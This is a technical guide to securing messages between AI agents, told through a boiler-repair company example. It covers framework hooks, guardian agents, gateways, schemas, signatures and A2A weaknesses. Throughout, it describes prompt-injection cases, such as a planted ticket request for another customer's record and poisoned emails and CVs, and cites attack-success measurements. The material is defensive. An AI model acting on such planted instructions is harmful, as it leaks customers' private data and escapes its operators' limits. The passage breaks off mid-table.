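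A callback belongs to one agent, while a plugin applies to every agent, model and tool managed by a runner, the component that executes the agents. The Agent Development Kit's *Plugins* recommends plugins for security rules. If the boiler company added a sixth agent under the same runner, the existing plugin would cover it. With callbacks, a developer would have to remember to add one to the new agent.

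The order of plugins can undo this advantage. The Python version of ADK runs plugins in the order listed and stops at the first one that returns a value. If a company uses plugins for both caching and security, as ADK's documentation suggests, and lists the cache first, a stored answer will end the chain before the security plugin runs. ADK will also skip the agent's own callbacks.

Return values can cause a failure that is harder to notice. In Python, ADK does not count an empty dictionary as a result when an ordinary callback returns it before a tool call. If a developer returns one to mean "refused", the call is not blocked and the next callback runs as usual. For plugins, any value except `None` counts as a result. A reviewer could miss this difference, so the company should test that a refusal prevents the tool from running.

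Pydantic AI, a Python framework, also has guardrails for inputs, outputs and tools. Pydantic describes four verdicts: allow, replace, block and retry. After a replacement, the remaining guardrails check the new text, so Pydantic advises starting with one that removes secrets. In ADK, a plugin that returned the cleaned text would end the chain and skip the later checks, though it could instead edit the text in place and return nothing. Pydantic's sample code attaches the guardrails to one agent, so a developer who followed it would have to attach them again to each new agent.

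All these hooks cover only what the framework runs, so a script that queries the database directly bypasses them. The hooks can check the question to the supplier's agent and its reply, but none of the steps in between. A check in ordinary code usually adds a few milliseconds, while one that uses a second language model adds a whole model call. For a company with several frameworks, upkeep is a bigger problem than the delay. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* argues that rules in framework-specific hooks become fragmented and tied to the way each agent is built. Microsoft is promoting its own alternative, but the differences between these three frameworks support this claim.

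### The OWASP Agent Control Standard

The OWASP-supported *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is separate from the Microsoft project with the same initials. It describes an open standard for the hooks that agent platforms should expose and for enforcing safety policies through them. A company could then write a policy once and use it in several frameworks.

*Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) describes a standard in which the software that runs the agent pauses before an action and sends the details to a separate "guardian agent", including the tool, its arguments, the agent's identity and the earlier conversation. The guardian can permit, deny, change or defer the action, or ask about it. The points where the software pauses, called hooks, cover user messages, tool calls, memory reads and writes, and the creation of new agents. The standard also calls for a live list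 of each agent's models, tools, memory stores and MCP servers, which would help keep the boundary inventory current. Fogel works for Pillar Security, which sells agent security products and helped to found the standard.

OWASP's *Extending A2A*, apparently from a forerunner of the standard, shows how this could work between agents:

1. Agent A prepares a message for agent B but sends it first to the guardian.
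2. The guardian allows the message, changes it or refuses it.
3. Agent A carries out the guardian's decision. If the guardian allows the message, agent A sends it to agent B.
4. Agent B replies, and agent A sends the reply to the guardian before using it.

In one of OWASP's examples, an agent asks another for a diagnosis and attaches a patient's record. The guardian masks the name, date of birth and insurance number but leaves the symptoms and laboratory results, which the other agent needs.

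Each exchange passes through the guardian twice, so a guardian that uses a language model adds two model calls. The larger weakness is that agent A has to enforce the guardian's decision. If ordinary code around the model enforces it, a deceived model can't skip the check. But the boiler company couldn't tell whether the supplier's agent obeyed its own guardian, so it would still need to check messages on its side.

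The standard is also new, with version 0.1.0 released on 27 May 2026. The roadmap in a copy of the project's repository, *Agent Control Standard*, leaves support for denying and changing A2A and MCP messages until version 3. A company that needs these checks now would have to build or buy them.

### Checks in the orchestration layer

The orchestration layer is the code that starts agents and carries work between them. In a hub arrangement, all eight routes between the boiler company's agents run through it. It also has information that the agents lack, such as who opened the ticket and which jobs have already run. AWS recommends that this layer validate messages against a schema, a machine-readable definition of what they may contain. AWS also recommends giving each workflow narrow permissions and using circuit breakers, which stop calls to a component after repeated failures. These measures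 help keep one agent's failure from spreading or sending work down an unexpected path.

The check needs to run in ordinary code. The boiler company's orchestrator is itself a language model, so an instruction in its prompt to refuse suspicious jobs would be a weak defence. It is safer to let the orchestrator propose a job and have code compare the proposal with the ticket before the records agent starts.

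This adds little delay. Paul and Nandy's four defences, including a classifier, took about 15 milliseconds per message. Keeping the rules in one place makes them easy to review, but every team that adds an agent or a new kind of job has to change the same code.

A specialist agent bypasses the layer when it uses its own tools, as the records agent does when it queries the database and the notification agent does when it reads the case file and sends the email. Weak permissions are also a risk, because someone who can change the workflow could remove the check. AWS warns against letting any user or program in an account start, stop or modify any workflow. If an agent is opaque, the layer examines the messages sent to and from the agent, as hooks do.

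### Gateways for A2A and MCP traffic

A gateway, or proxy, is a separate program between sender and receiver. Because it works with the protocol rather than the framework, one set of rules can cover agents built with OpenAI's library, ADK or anything else that uses A2A or MCP.

Several suppliers offer gateways. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes a service that handles encryption and authentication, applies the same access policies to all agents and screens messages for prompt injection. agentgateway's *Introduction* describes an open-source proxy that handles A2A and MCP traffic, model calls and ordinary web services. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* points out that MCP has no component that decides whether a particular tool call should run. Microsoft's toolkit adds one between the client and the tool servers, where ordinary code allows the call, denies it or requires approval. These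 are suppliers' accounts of their own products, not independent tests.

A gateway can hold a message until its checks finish, and it is often the easiest way to check an opaque agent's messages. The boiler company could route all A2A traffic with the supplier through a gateway without the supplier having to change its agent. The gateway could enforce the company's limits on outgoing questions and on replies.

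However, a gateway often has too little information about the reason for a call. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with permission to post on Slack. Posting a meeting summary is safe, but the same permission becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. A gateway that checked each call separately would allow posts in both cases. It would also allow a lookup of customer 2071, unless the call identified the ticket and the gateway could find out who had opened it.

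A gateway has to decrypt messages to check their content, so it holds readable copies of everything that passes through it. AWS recommends encrypting individual messages that cross trust boundaries, as well as the connection that carries them. A gateway without the keys to those messages can still limit who contacts whom, but it cannot check their content. The company must either give the gateway the keys or leave content checks to the receiver.

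Messages that stay inside one program bypass the gateway. If the orchestrator and the ticket reader run in the same program, for example, the summary never reaches the network. Agents can also avoid the gateway if they have another connection to the tool, so the company needs network rules that block direct connections. One team can maintain the gateway's rules for the whole company, but the gateway is another service to keep running. Each call takes longer because of the extra network hop and any screening. If the gateway fails, the company has to choose between stopping its agents and letting their messages through unchecked.

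### Message queues with a schema registry

A queue stores messages until a receiver is ready for them. A schema registry is a shared catalogue of the formats that messages on each queue must follow, including older versions. With both in place, software can reject a badly formed message before any agent reads it. For instance, the boiler company's ticket queue could accept a ticket number and refuse a paragraph of text.

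The registry may not enforce these formats. In many systems, the sender's software fetches the format and checks the message against it before publishing. A program that skips this check can put a message in the wrong format on the queue, so the receiver should repeat the check unless the queue performs it.

Unlike a direct call, a message may wait in a queue for hours. Encrypting the connection protects the message while it travels, but doesn't let the receiver verify it after it has been queued. AWS therefore recommends signing the messages themselves, with separate keys for each trust zone. Many queues can also deliver a message twice after a fault. An agent that books repair visits should recognise the second copy by its identifier, or the customer may get two engineers.

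The tests are fast, but messages have to wait in the queue, so it suits new tickets and other jobs that can wait rather than a lookup that another agent needs at once. Format changes need planning, because old messages may still be in the queue when the new version goes live. Agents that call each other directly bypass the queue, as does anyone who writes straight to the case file. An opaque agent is covered only if its owner agrees to use the queue, or if the boiler company's own code receives the supplier's reply and converts it first.

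A registry checks a message's form, so an instruction planted in a free-text field will pass.

### Checks inside the receiving tool or application

The last chance to check a request is in the program that carries it out. When a manager agent calls specialists, OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. The check then runs no matter which agent made the request, even if the request came by a route that the inventory missed. The action can't take effect until the check finishes.

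A tool receives exact arguments but little information about where they came from. The database can confirm that customer 2071 exists, but the customer number doesn't show that the request began in someone else's ticket. The lookup therefore also needs the ticket number, which ordinary code must supply. If the records agent supplied it, a planted instruction could make the agent give the number of a ticket that customer 2071 had once opened. Tool gates, which allow or block requested actions, depend on trustworthy facts like this.

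Comparing two customer numbers takes almost no time. Maintaining the checks is harder, because every tool needs its own rules, and a company may be unable to change an older application or one that it rents. An agent could also bypass the check and retrieve the record through another tool that reaches the same data, such as a reporting tool with its own database password.

This pattern protects the company from an opaque agent's requests, whatever happens inside that agent. It does not protect data that the company sends out, because only the supplier can put checks inside its own tools.

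### Choosing patterns for the boiler company

The boiler company would begin with the lookup and the email service, where a mistake exposes private data, and put checks inside both. Next it would add code in the orchestration layer to check the ticket reader's summary, and a gateway for traffic with the supplier. It would not need a schema registry for one queue that carries only ticket numbers, because the orchestration code can check those itself. Framework hooks would be useful for recording the source of each case file entry if the company built its agents with one framework.

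Other applications will need other combinations:

| Situation | Pattern to start with | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| One team runs all its agents in one framework | Hooks that apply to every agent | Checks inside tools that other programs can reach |
| A central orchestrator assigns all the work | Code in the orchestration layer | Checks on the tools and stores that specialists use directly |
| Agents use several frameworks or many MCP servers | A gateway | Network rules that close direct routes |
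| Another company runs one of the agents | A gateway on the company's own side | Strict limits on outgoing data and a narrow format for replies |
| Many programs exchange jobs that can wait | A queue with a schema registry | Signed messages, and a test for repeats |
| Agents share a case file or long-term memory | A check inside the store on every write | A record of who wrote each entry |
| Outside software posts to a webhook | A gateway or a check in the receiving application | Proof of the sender's identity |
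| An action exposes private data or is hard to undo | A check inside the tool | A person's approval for doubtful cases |

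## Defining what a message between agents may contain

Every check the boiler company runs needs a definition of an acceptable message. Agents often exchange ordinary prose, which leaves code almost nothing to test. A message contract replaces the prose with a fixed set of fields and states what each field may contain. The contract consists of a schema, which software can enforce without any other information, and a set of rules, which code checks using the company's own records.

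OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends extracting only specific fields from outside material, because attackers can put instructions in free-form text. It adds that this greatly reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

### A schema for the ticket reader's message

The ticket reader's findings reach the records agent through the orchestrator. Code in the orchestration layer should forward them unchanged, because an orchestrator that retells them can introduce errors. Each message makes one request, so a ticket with two requests produces two messages. A short schema, written in the widely used JSON Schema format, might look like this:

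```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "required": ["request", "customer_id", "boiler_year"],
  "properties": {
    "request": {"enum": ["order_status", "part_fit", "own_details", "other"]},
    "customer_id": {"type": ["string", "null"], "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}$"},
    "part_number": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^P[0-9]{5}$"},
    "boiler_year": {"type": ["integer", "null"], "minimum": 1970, "maximum": 2026},
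    "customer_text": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 500}
  }
}
```

The `additionalProperties` line makes the validator reject any field that the schema does not list. Without it, a message could include an extra field called `instructions` and still pass. The company's code then applies the rules that depend on other information:

| Field | What the schema enforces | What the company's code adds |
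|---|---|---|
| `request` | One of four values | Each value leads to a fixed kind of lookup, and "other" goes to a person |
| `customer_id` | Four digits, or null for someone who is not a customer | The number must match the ticket's owner in the ticket store |
| `part_number` | The letter P and five digits, if present | The part must be in the catalogue |
| `boiler_year` | A year from 1970 to 2026, or null if the customer did not give one | No order for a part goes ahead while the year is null |
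| `customer_text` | At most 500 characters | Code removes this field before the records agent receives the message |

The schema has no ticket number because code supplies it. If code also supplied the customer number, no planted request could name another customer. However, if the field stays in the schema, a mismatch alerts the company to an attack or a copying mistake. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) also has code supply permissions. Its handoff schema includes a list of allowed actions, but the control software computes the list at each handoff and ignores whatever the sending agent claims.

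Many model providers can enforce a schema while the model is writing. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the model then cannot omit a required field or invent a value outside a closed list. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* treats this as the first of several layers and recommends a second check in ordinary code just before the tool runs. The second check covers facts the model cannot know, such as who owns a ticket, and relationships between fields. According to AWS, a common mistake is to check what users type but not the parameters an agent generates.

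### The planted request with and without a summary field

Under this contract, the outsider's ticket about the pump produces two messages. One has the request `part_fit` and passes. The other has the request `own_details` and the customer number 2071. The schema accepts it because 2071 has four digits, but the code refuses it because the ticket store shows a different owner. Rewording the planted passage would not help the outsider, since no value of `request` means "send someone else's record".

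Now suppose a developer adds a `summary` field to give the records agent some background. The deceived ticket reader can send a single message with the request `part_fit` and the outsider's own details in the other fields, and write in the summary that the customer also wants the record of customer 2071. Every field is valid, and the records agent, which has access to the whole database, may read the summary and look up 2071. Only a check inside the lookup would still protect the record.

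Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, measured how much protection a message format gives if it allows free text. They started with 649 malicious emails that had each made a GPT-5-mini agent send an unauthorised message. When the agent had to put its summary of the email into JSON fields but kept its email tool, 92 of the attacks (14%) still worked. When one agent read the email and a separate agent held the email tool, 2 attacks worked. No attacks worked when both measures were used.

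The combined system's fields included a free-text summary. Planted content reached 63.7% of those summaries, but the second agent never acted on it. Cheng and Tsao suggest that the content had lost its persuasive framing by then, but they did not test attacks written to survive a summary. Some of the 649 attacks might also have failed on a second attempt with no defence, because the pool contained only attacks that had already succeeded once. It is safer to conclude that the separation of tools accounted for most of the protection, and that whether an attack succeeds through a summary field depends on the receiving model.

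Some jobs need the customer's own words, such as a complaint that a person will read. A field named `customer_text` is safe only if code controls where the text goes. *Trident* (2026), a design for agents that must handle untrusted data, divides every reply into control fields and payload fields. A control field has a finite set of possible values, and the planning model may read it. A payload field can hold free text, but the planning model receives only a label for it. The model can use the label to place the text in the body of an email, and code inserts the text without the model reading it. The boiler company could treat `customer_text` this way, and could also run a classifier over it.

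### How much of an attack a narrow reply can carry

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) examines what an attacker can still do when replies have very few possible values. In one example, an assistant must find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it contains an invoice. An attacker can write a file that gets a false "yes", and the assistant will then email that file to the accounts department. The attacker cannot use the file to make the assistant send other files or change the recipient. The attacker could get the same result by submitting a genuine-looking invoice.

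Reading each document separately matters as much as keeping the answers narrow. When an assistant scores job applications, a hidden instruction in one CV can raise that candidate's score. If the same model reads all the CVs together, the instruction can also lower other candidates' scores. When a reply must include some text, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest strict limits, such as at most 30 characters for the name of a library function. They think an instruction is unlikely, though not impossible, to survive such formatting.

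A wrong value can do serious harm without containing any instruction. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of an agent that makes the payment its user wanted, but to a bank account the attacker chose. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes an attacker who changes the answer to "Is this issue marked as critical?" from false to true, or disguises one item in a list so that the agent picks it. For the boiler company, a false "yes" to whether a boiler is leaking gas might bring an engineer out at night, but it would be far more dangerous if it also authorised a refund.

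Influence can be measured in bits. A reply with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes or no carries one bit and a choice among eight items three. In the ticket reader's message, `request` has 4 possible values and `boiler_year` has 58, counting null. If the catalogue lists 2,000 parts, `part_number` has 2,001, because the message can also omit it. The customer number adds nothing, since only one value passes the check. That makes 4 × 58 × 2,001 = 464,232 possible messages, or about 19 bits. A field of 500 ordinary keyboard characters can carry about 3,300 bits.

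*Trident* enforces a limit of this kind. Each control value that the planning model reads uses up part of an influence budget, β, measured in bits. Failed queries and refusals use up a second budget, σ, because an attacker who can cause a refusal can affect what the planner does next. With the trusted inputs and the models' randomness held fixed, the attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action. If the two budgets total three bits, the attacker has at most eight options, and if both are zero, the attacker cannot change the course of action. The paper includes a computer-checked proof of this limit. The limit does not restrict how harmful those options can be, so *Trident* also checks every action against a policy.

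Restricting replies to a narrow set of types hinders agents little in some jobs and a lot in others. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let a model that read untrusted data pass only numbers, true-or-false values and items from closed lists to an agent that could act.

| Task | Attack success rate, before and after | Tasks completed without an attack, before and after |
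|---|---|---|
| Shopping online | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Scheduling a meeting | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Fixing a software bug | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

A bug report is harder to fit into a closed list than a meeting time. The agent that had to fix the bug did not read the report. It received only a category, some file and line numbers, and a repair plan from another agent that had not read the report. Jacob and colleagues also recommend keeping lists short, because a long list of harmless numbers could encode a sentence. A single number without an upper limit could do the same, so it makes sense to give every numeric field a range.

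### Output for databases, browsers and other programs

A message that satisfies its schema can still harm the program that receives it. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) describes a bank's chatbot whose answer contains a script. If the bank's website displays the answer without encoding it, the script runs in the customer's browser and exposes the customer's session to an attacker. A filter on the customer's input could miss the script, because the model generated it. Programs should therefore encode a model's text for the system that receives it, as they would encode text from an untrusted user.

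Links also need checking because a correctly encoded link can still leak data. A deceived agent can put a customer's address in a URL, and whoever runs that site receives it when the customer clicks. Images can be worse because some chat programs fetch them as soon as they display the message. Instead of writing a link, the notification agent could choose a page from a fixed list, such as `track_order`, and code could build the link. Code can also remove external images and invisible characters, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn can hide data inside an ordinary email.

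For a database, the model should supply only the values of a parameterised query. Such a query can still fetch customer 2071's record, so the comparison with the ticket's owner remains necessary. Encoding cannot make generated code safe to run. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections the job needs. The program can still leak data through its legitimate output, such as a chart that displays private figures.

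Results returned to an agent also need limits. AWS advises companies to cap the size of tool outputs and log every cut, so that an agent does not unknowingly reason from an incomplete result. It also advises replacing raw error messages with a short failure category, because the originals can reveal system details that help an attacker.

### Rules that disappear from summaries

Messages also lose information when nobody is attacking. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied summaries that one agent writes for another in *Facts Without Rules*. They wrote 36 short scenarios from fields such as scheduling, human resources and medical administration. Each included facts that the next agent needed, some sensitive information, and rules about how that information could be used. In one, a person has an appointment with an immigration lawyer, and the coordinator may learn only that the person is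 unavailable.

A language model scored how well each rule and each necessary fact survived, from 1 for intact to 0 for missing. In GPT-5-mini's ordinary handoff summaries, rules averaged 0.95 and facts 0.99. When summaries were limited to 25 words, the average for rules fell to 0.69, while facts stayed at nearly 1. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the average for rules fell from 0.88 to 0.58. The researchers' own scenarios may understate the problem, because in 493 agent records from another research group, rules scored 0.47 in ordinary summaries and 0.28 in short ones.

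Wang and colleagues then tested what the next agent did with a sensitive fact, using 12 scenarios and four kinds of request, for 48 trials per condition. GPT-5-mini disclosed the fact in 2 trials when an explicit rule was attached and in all 48 without the rule. The wording of the rule also mattered in a separate test, where "use discretion" led to 35 leaks and a polite request not to disclose the fact led to 6.

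Putting the handoff into a schema did not solve the problem. When a model filled in a schema designed to protect privacy, GPT-5-mini leaked in 11 of 48 trials, compared with 8 for free text. DeepSeek-R1-32B leaked in 6, compared with 9. The large improvement came when the researchers attached a list of permitted audiences to every fact, which cut leaks to 0 of 48 on both models. A second test compared correct lists with damaged ones:

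| Handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct list of audiences | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| Misspelt or obscured field name | 23 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 14 of 48 |
| Inverted list | 44 of 48 | 38 of 48 | 35 of 48 |
| No rule at all | 43 of 48 | 39 of 48 | 36 of 48 |

A validator that rejects unknown fields would catch a misspelt field name before any agent read the message. It would still accept an inverted list, because the format would be valid even though the content was wrong. The test also relied on the receiving model to follow the list. Code could apply the list more reliably by removing a fact before sending the message to an agent outside the fact's audience.

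The researchers made the correct lists by hand from their answer key, so 0 of 48 is a best-case result. When they deliberately mislabelled 5% of the audiences, GPT-5-mini leaked in 2 trials, and at 30% it leaked in 11. The boiler company's database already separates addresses from order numbers, so code can prevent some of these errors by giving each type of field a fixed audience. A rule that appears only in a customer's words, such as a request not to tell the landlord about a repair, still depends on a model detecting it.

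### Facts that fade between agents

In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) found that handoffs between agents can lose facts that determine which rule applies. Their agents handled 100 variants of a bank's checks on new customers, including checks for money laundering. The researchers compared a single agent, a chain of three agents, and an orchestrator with specialist agents. They counted a fact as lost if its key terms appeared in none of the handoffs on its path.

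When facts had to cross two boundaries, the orchestrator design on Qwen2.5-32B lost 22 of the 26 that its agents had discovered (85%). The chain lost 9 of 16, and the single agent, which had no handoffs, lost none. On GPT-4.1-mini, the orchestrator design lost only 1 of 18.

The lost information led to opposite mistakes. In one scenario, the agents failed to pass on that a company had a hidden owner, so nobody checked the owner against the sanctions lists. In another, a customer had the same name as a politically exposed person, someone whose public position calls for extra checks. One agent found that the birth date and nationality did not match, but this never reached the deciding agent, which escalated the innocent customer's case.

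These figures do not show how often current agents lose such facts. Both models are old, the counts are small, and the stronger model lost far fewer facts. The agents also handled the case correctly from start to finish in only 8 of the 596 runs in the main comparison. Li and Wang note that better instructions for writing handoffs might reduce the effect.

They suggest defining what a handoff must contain, though they did not test this. Two other papers support passing on the original information. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), summaries could turn an order to stop into a caution, but passing on the restriction directly lost nothing in 120 trials. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) traces most losses to summaries of summaries and finds that writing each summary from the original record removed those losses. The boiler company can follow this advice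 without showing the ticket to every agent. The ticket reader fills in `boiler_year` once, and code copies the value into each later message. A signed list of requirements would also let a later agent detect when one is missing.

### Valid messages with wrong content

A schema can confirm that a message has the right form, but not that its content is true. If the supplier's agent replies with part number P20714 and a quantity of 6, the message is valid even if the warehouse is empty. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends separate fields for verified facts and unverified hypotheses, and forbids later agents from treating a hypothesis as a fact without independent evidence. The supplier's quantity would go in the hypothesis field until the supplier confirmed an order.

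Nor can the schema tell whether a request is permitted, since 2071 is a valid customer number in any ticket.

Completeness is the hardest to check. Making `boiler_year` a required field stops the ticket reader from leaving it out, but the model can still write null when the customer gave the year. When the field is null, code could search the original ticket for a four-digit number between 1970 and 2026 and flag the message if it finds one. This search would miss a customer who wrote that the boiler was "about twenty years old". The notification agent could therefore state the boiler's age in its reply, or say that the company does not know it, and ask the customer to confirm before anyone ships the pump.

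## Verifying who sent a message and that it was not altered

A reply from the supplier's agent with part number P20714 and a quantity of 6 satisfies the boiler company's schema even if an impostor wrote it or a program along the way changed the quantity from 0 to 6. Mutual TLS can confirm that the company is connected to the real supplier, and a digital signature can show that nobody altered the message, but neither shows whether the pump is in stock.

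### Mutual TLS and message signatures

TLS is the protocol that encrypts traffic between browsers and secure websites. The server proves its identity with a certificate, a file in which a trusted authority links a public key to a named owner. In mutual TLS the client presents a certificate too, so each program can verify the other. If someone on the network changes the data, the receiving software detects it.

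*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that mutual TLS protection ends at each hop and does not cover messages in relays, queues or logs. If the boiler company's gateway decrypts the supplier's reply and forwards it over a second connection, the orchestrator can verify only that the reply came from the gateway, and anyone who controls the gateway could change the quantity.

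A signature stays with the message. The sender's software uses a private key to compute a short value from the message's exact bytes, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if even one character has changed. The orchestrator could therefore check the supplier's signature after the reply passed through the gateway.

A message authentication code, such as HMAC, is a simpler alternative that uses the same secret key to create and check the code. It detects changes, but any program that can check a message can also forge one. If all the company's agents shared a key, the code would not show which of them had written a message.

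Signatures need some care in practice:

- JSON allows the same data with different spacing or field order, which would change the bytes. The software should put each message into a standard, or canonical, form before signing or checking it.
- Ordinary code should hold the private key. If the key appeared in a prompt, a deceived model could reveal it.
- An old message keeps its valid signature. The signed data should therefore include the task's identifier and a value that the sender uses only once, so that the receiver can reject a repeat.

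Signing each message does not by itself protect the order of a conversation. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026), each signed message also contains a hash of the previous one, which is a short fingerprint computed from that message's bytes. If someone replaces an earlier message, its hash no longer matches the one in the next message. The paper proves that an attacker could fool an auditor only by forging a signature or finding two messages with the same hash, both of which are practically impossible. The proof covers messages signed by honest agents and the history those agents recorded. The scheme does not stop a dishonest agent from signing a false statement.

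### Protecting messages without signing keys

Signatures require every organisation to create, store and replace keys. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative for messages that pass through outside gateways or brokers. The sender transmits each message over several routes, and the receiver accepts it only if most of the copies match.

With five routes, three carry the full message and its hash, and two carry only the hash. The receiver needs the same hash from at least three routes. An attacker who alters the message can compute a new hash for it, so the protection comes entirely from requiring a majority of routes to agree.

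The researchers tested this against agent-in-the-middle attacks, in which an attacker rewrites messages between agents. No attack succeeded when the attacker controlled one or two of the five routes, and every attack succeeded with three or more. This result follows from the design, so the experiment is mainly a check that the software works as intended. A language model that judged each message used 35 times as many tokens in one deployment and, in a separate test, blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs.

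The routes have to be independent. Five routes through one provider offer no protection if an attacker controls that provider, but five routes split two, two and one among three providers can survive the loss of any one provider. Lun and colleagues did not test independent routes, because all the routes in their experiment shared the same underlying service. They also did not compare their method with signatures. For the boiler company, which has one supplier, managing a pair of keys would probably be easier than maintaining five independent routes.

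### Agent cards and their signatures in A2A

Version 1.0 of A2A relies mostly on the connection for security. Its specification requires encryption in production and requires servers to authenticate every request. It recommends, but does not require, that clients check the server's certificate. Clients can authenticate themselves in several ways, including mutual TLS, API keys and access tokens.

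The client learns which method to use from the agent card, which is usually at a standard web address on the agent's site. It reads the card before it has any reason to trust the agent. *Card Signing*, in the documentation for the agent framework AG2, explains that someone who altered the card could redirect the client's requests to another server, remove the need to authenticate, or advertise skills that the real agent lacks.

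A2A therefore allows the publisher to sign the card:

1. The publisher's software leaves out the signature field and any fields that the rules exclude, such as empty optional lists.
2. It puts the rest into canonical JSON, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces. For example, `{"name": "Pump stock", "description": ""}` becomes `{"description":"","name":"Pump stock"}`.
3. It signs this text with a private key and adds the signature to the card, along with the key's identifier.
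4. The client repeats the first two steps on the card it received and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

The specification makes signing optional and only recommends that clients verify a signature before trusting a card. In AG2's framework, developers have to turn on signing and verification separately.

The card may also include a web address for the public key. An impostor could sign a fake card with their own private key, include the address of the matching public key, and pass the check. The boiler company should obtain the supplier's public key another way, for example when the two companies sign their contract, and store it in its own list of trusted keys.

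Ghumare likewise distinguishes the card's integrity from the publisher's identity, and says the client must decide separately whether to give work to the organisation that owns the key. He also warns that a card's descriptions can contain planted instructions. A model that reads the card to choose an agent should treat it as text from outside, even if the signature is valid.

### Messages, tasks and webhooks in A2A

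The card's signature does not cover the messages that follow. According to Chen and colleagues, A2A defines no integrity fields for messages, their parts or artifacts, so even if the supplier signs its card, there is no standard place for a signature on its report of six pumps.

*End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026) describes a similar gap in agent protocols generally. These protocols secure each connection and authenticate the caller, but they don't provide evidence that would hold up in a later dispute about what the other party asserted. If the supplier denied reporting six pumps, the boiler company would have only its own logs. Chapman proposes a remedy in an experimental draft, not an adopted standard. Two companies could also agree to put signatures in A2A's extension fields, but both would have to write the code to create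 and check them.

A2A has stricter rules for access to tasks. The server must check the caller's permissions on every request and return only the tasks the caller may see. It should also give the same error for a forbidden task as for one that does not exist, because a different error would reveal which identifiers are real. The specification lets each agent define who may see what, so two compliant agents can have very different rules.

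For long tasks, the client can register a webhook by giving the remote agent an address for updates and credentials that the agent must include with each one. The client must check these credentials and should confirm that the update belongs to a task it started. The protocol allows repeated delivery, so the client may receive the same update twice. Ghumare recommends a different token for each webhook registration, so that a stolen token does not expose the others.

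A valid token shows that the sender knows a secret the company gave to the supplier. But the token is the same whatever the update contains, so anyone who steals it can report any quantity. Requiring the supplier to sign each update would prevent this, unless the thief also had the supplier's private key.

### Gaps in the protocol found by A2ABreak

An application can follow all of these rules and still be open to attack. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses that remain even when everyone follows the specification and turns on every optional safeguard. They used language models to turn the specification into 929 formal statements and then into a map of the protocol's states. They searched the map for attacks and reviewed by hand the 16 candidates that passed an automated check, confirming 11, rejecting four and finding one duplicate.

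They describe three of the weaknesses in detail:

| Weakness | Possible result | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation's identifier has no owner | Another authenticated client could add a task to the conversation and get answers based on its history | Tie each conversation to the client that started it |
| An agent knows only its immediate caller | A user who receives a request for credentials cannot tell which agent in the chain made it | Carry the origin and the chain of agents in a signed token, and make each credential usable only by the agent that asked for it |
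| Agents describe their own skills | A client sends private data to an agent that cannot do the work | Have a third party attest to sensitive skills |

The researchers analysed the specification, not products, so a particular server may already block some of these attacks. The argument for the first weakness also depends on how one reads the rules. The specification requires permission checks on every request and applies them to "tasks and other resources". Lotfi and colleagues interpret the binding rules as covering only tasks, but a cautious developer could apply them to conversations too. The researchers consider the first two weaknesses the most serious and are working with the protocol's maintainers to fix them.

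Until then, the boiler company can start a new conversation with the supplier for each case, so that no conversation contains more than one customer's details. Its code can also reject any request from the supplier's agent for credentials, since a stock check does not need them.

### A signed list of requirements

An attacker or a careless summary can also change what the user asked for. Chen and colleagues tested whether signatures could protect a user's requirements as they passed between agents. Their system turned each requirement into a quote and a rule that code can check. For the boiler company, one item might look like this, in simplified form:

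```json
{
  "source_quote": "It has to fit my 1998 boiler",
  "predicate": "boiler_year eq 1998"
}
```

The system worked as follows:

1. An orchestrator read the request and listed each mandatory requirement as an exact quote and a rule.
2. Code removed any item whose quote did not appear in the request or whose rule it could not interpret.
3. Code added the task's identifier and a one-time value, put the list into canonical form and signed it.
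4. A relay passed the list to two worker agents and a merger, the agent that made the final decision. Code checked the signature and stopped the job if it was invalid.
5. Each worker proposed values for some of the settings, and the merger combined them.
6. Code tested the merger's decision against every rule. If the decision broke a rule, the merger had one chance to correct it. After a second failure, the system refused to act.

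The researchers compared this with handoffs in free text and in ordinary JSON, both without a final check. They also tested JSON checked by a second language model, and an unsigned version of the list with the same code checks.

The experiment used 48 artificial tasks about computer access, payment approvals and new vendors. Each task had three settings, two mandatory requirements, and preferences that would lead the merger to break one of the requirements if that requirement disappeared. A decision counted as unsafe if it broke either original requirement and the system still carried it out.

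The tests included one condition with no interference and one in which a language model shortened the handoff to at most 120 words. The other three conditions were attacks. In the first, the relay weakened or removed a requirement. In the second, a worker received a false tool result with a notice that the user had revised the requirement. In the third, the merger received a false tool result with an instruction to treat the requirement only as advice.

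### How signed lists performed

The main test used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. These are the shares of runs that ended in an unsafe decision:

| Condition | Free text | JSON | JSON with model checker | Unsigned list | Signed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 62.5% | 56.2% | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
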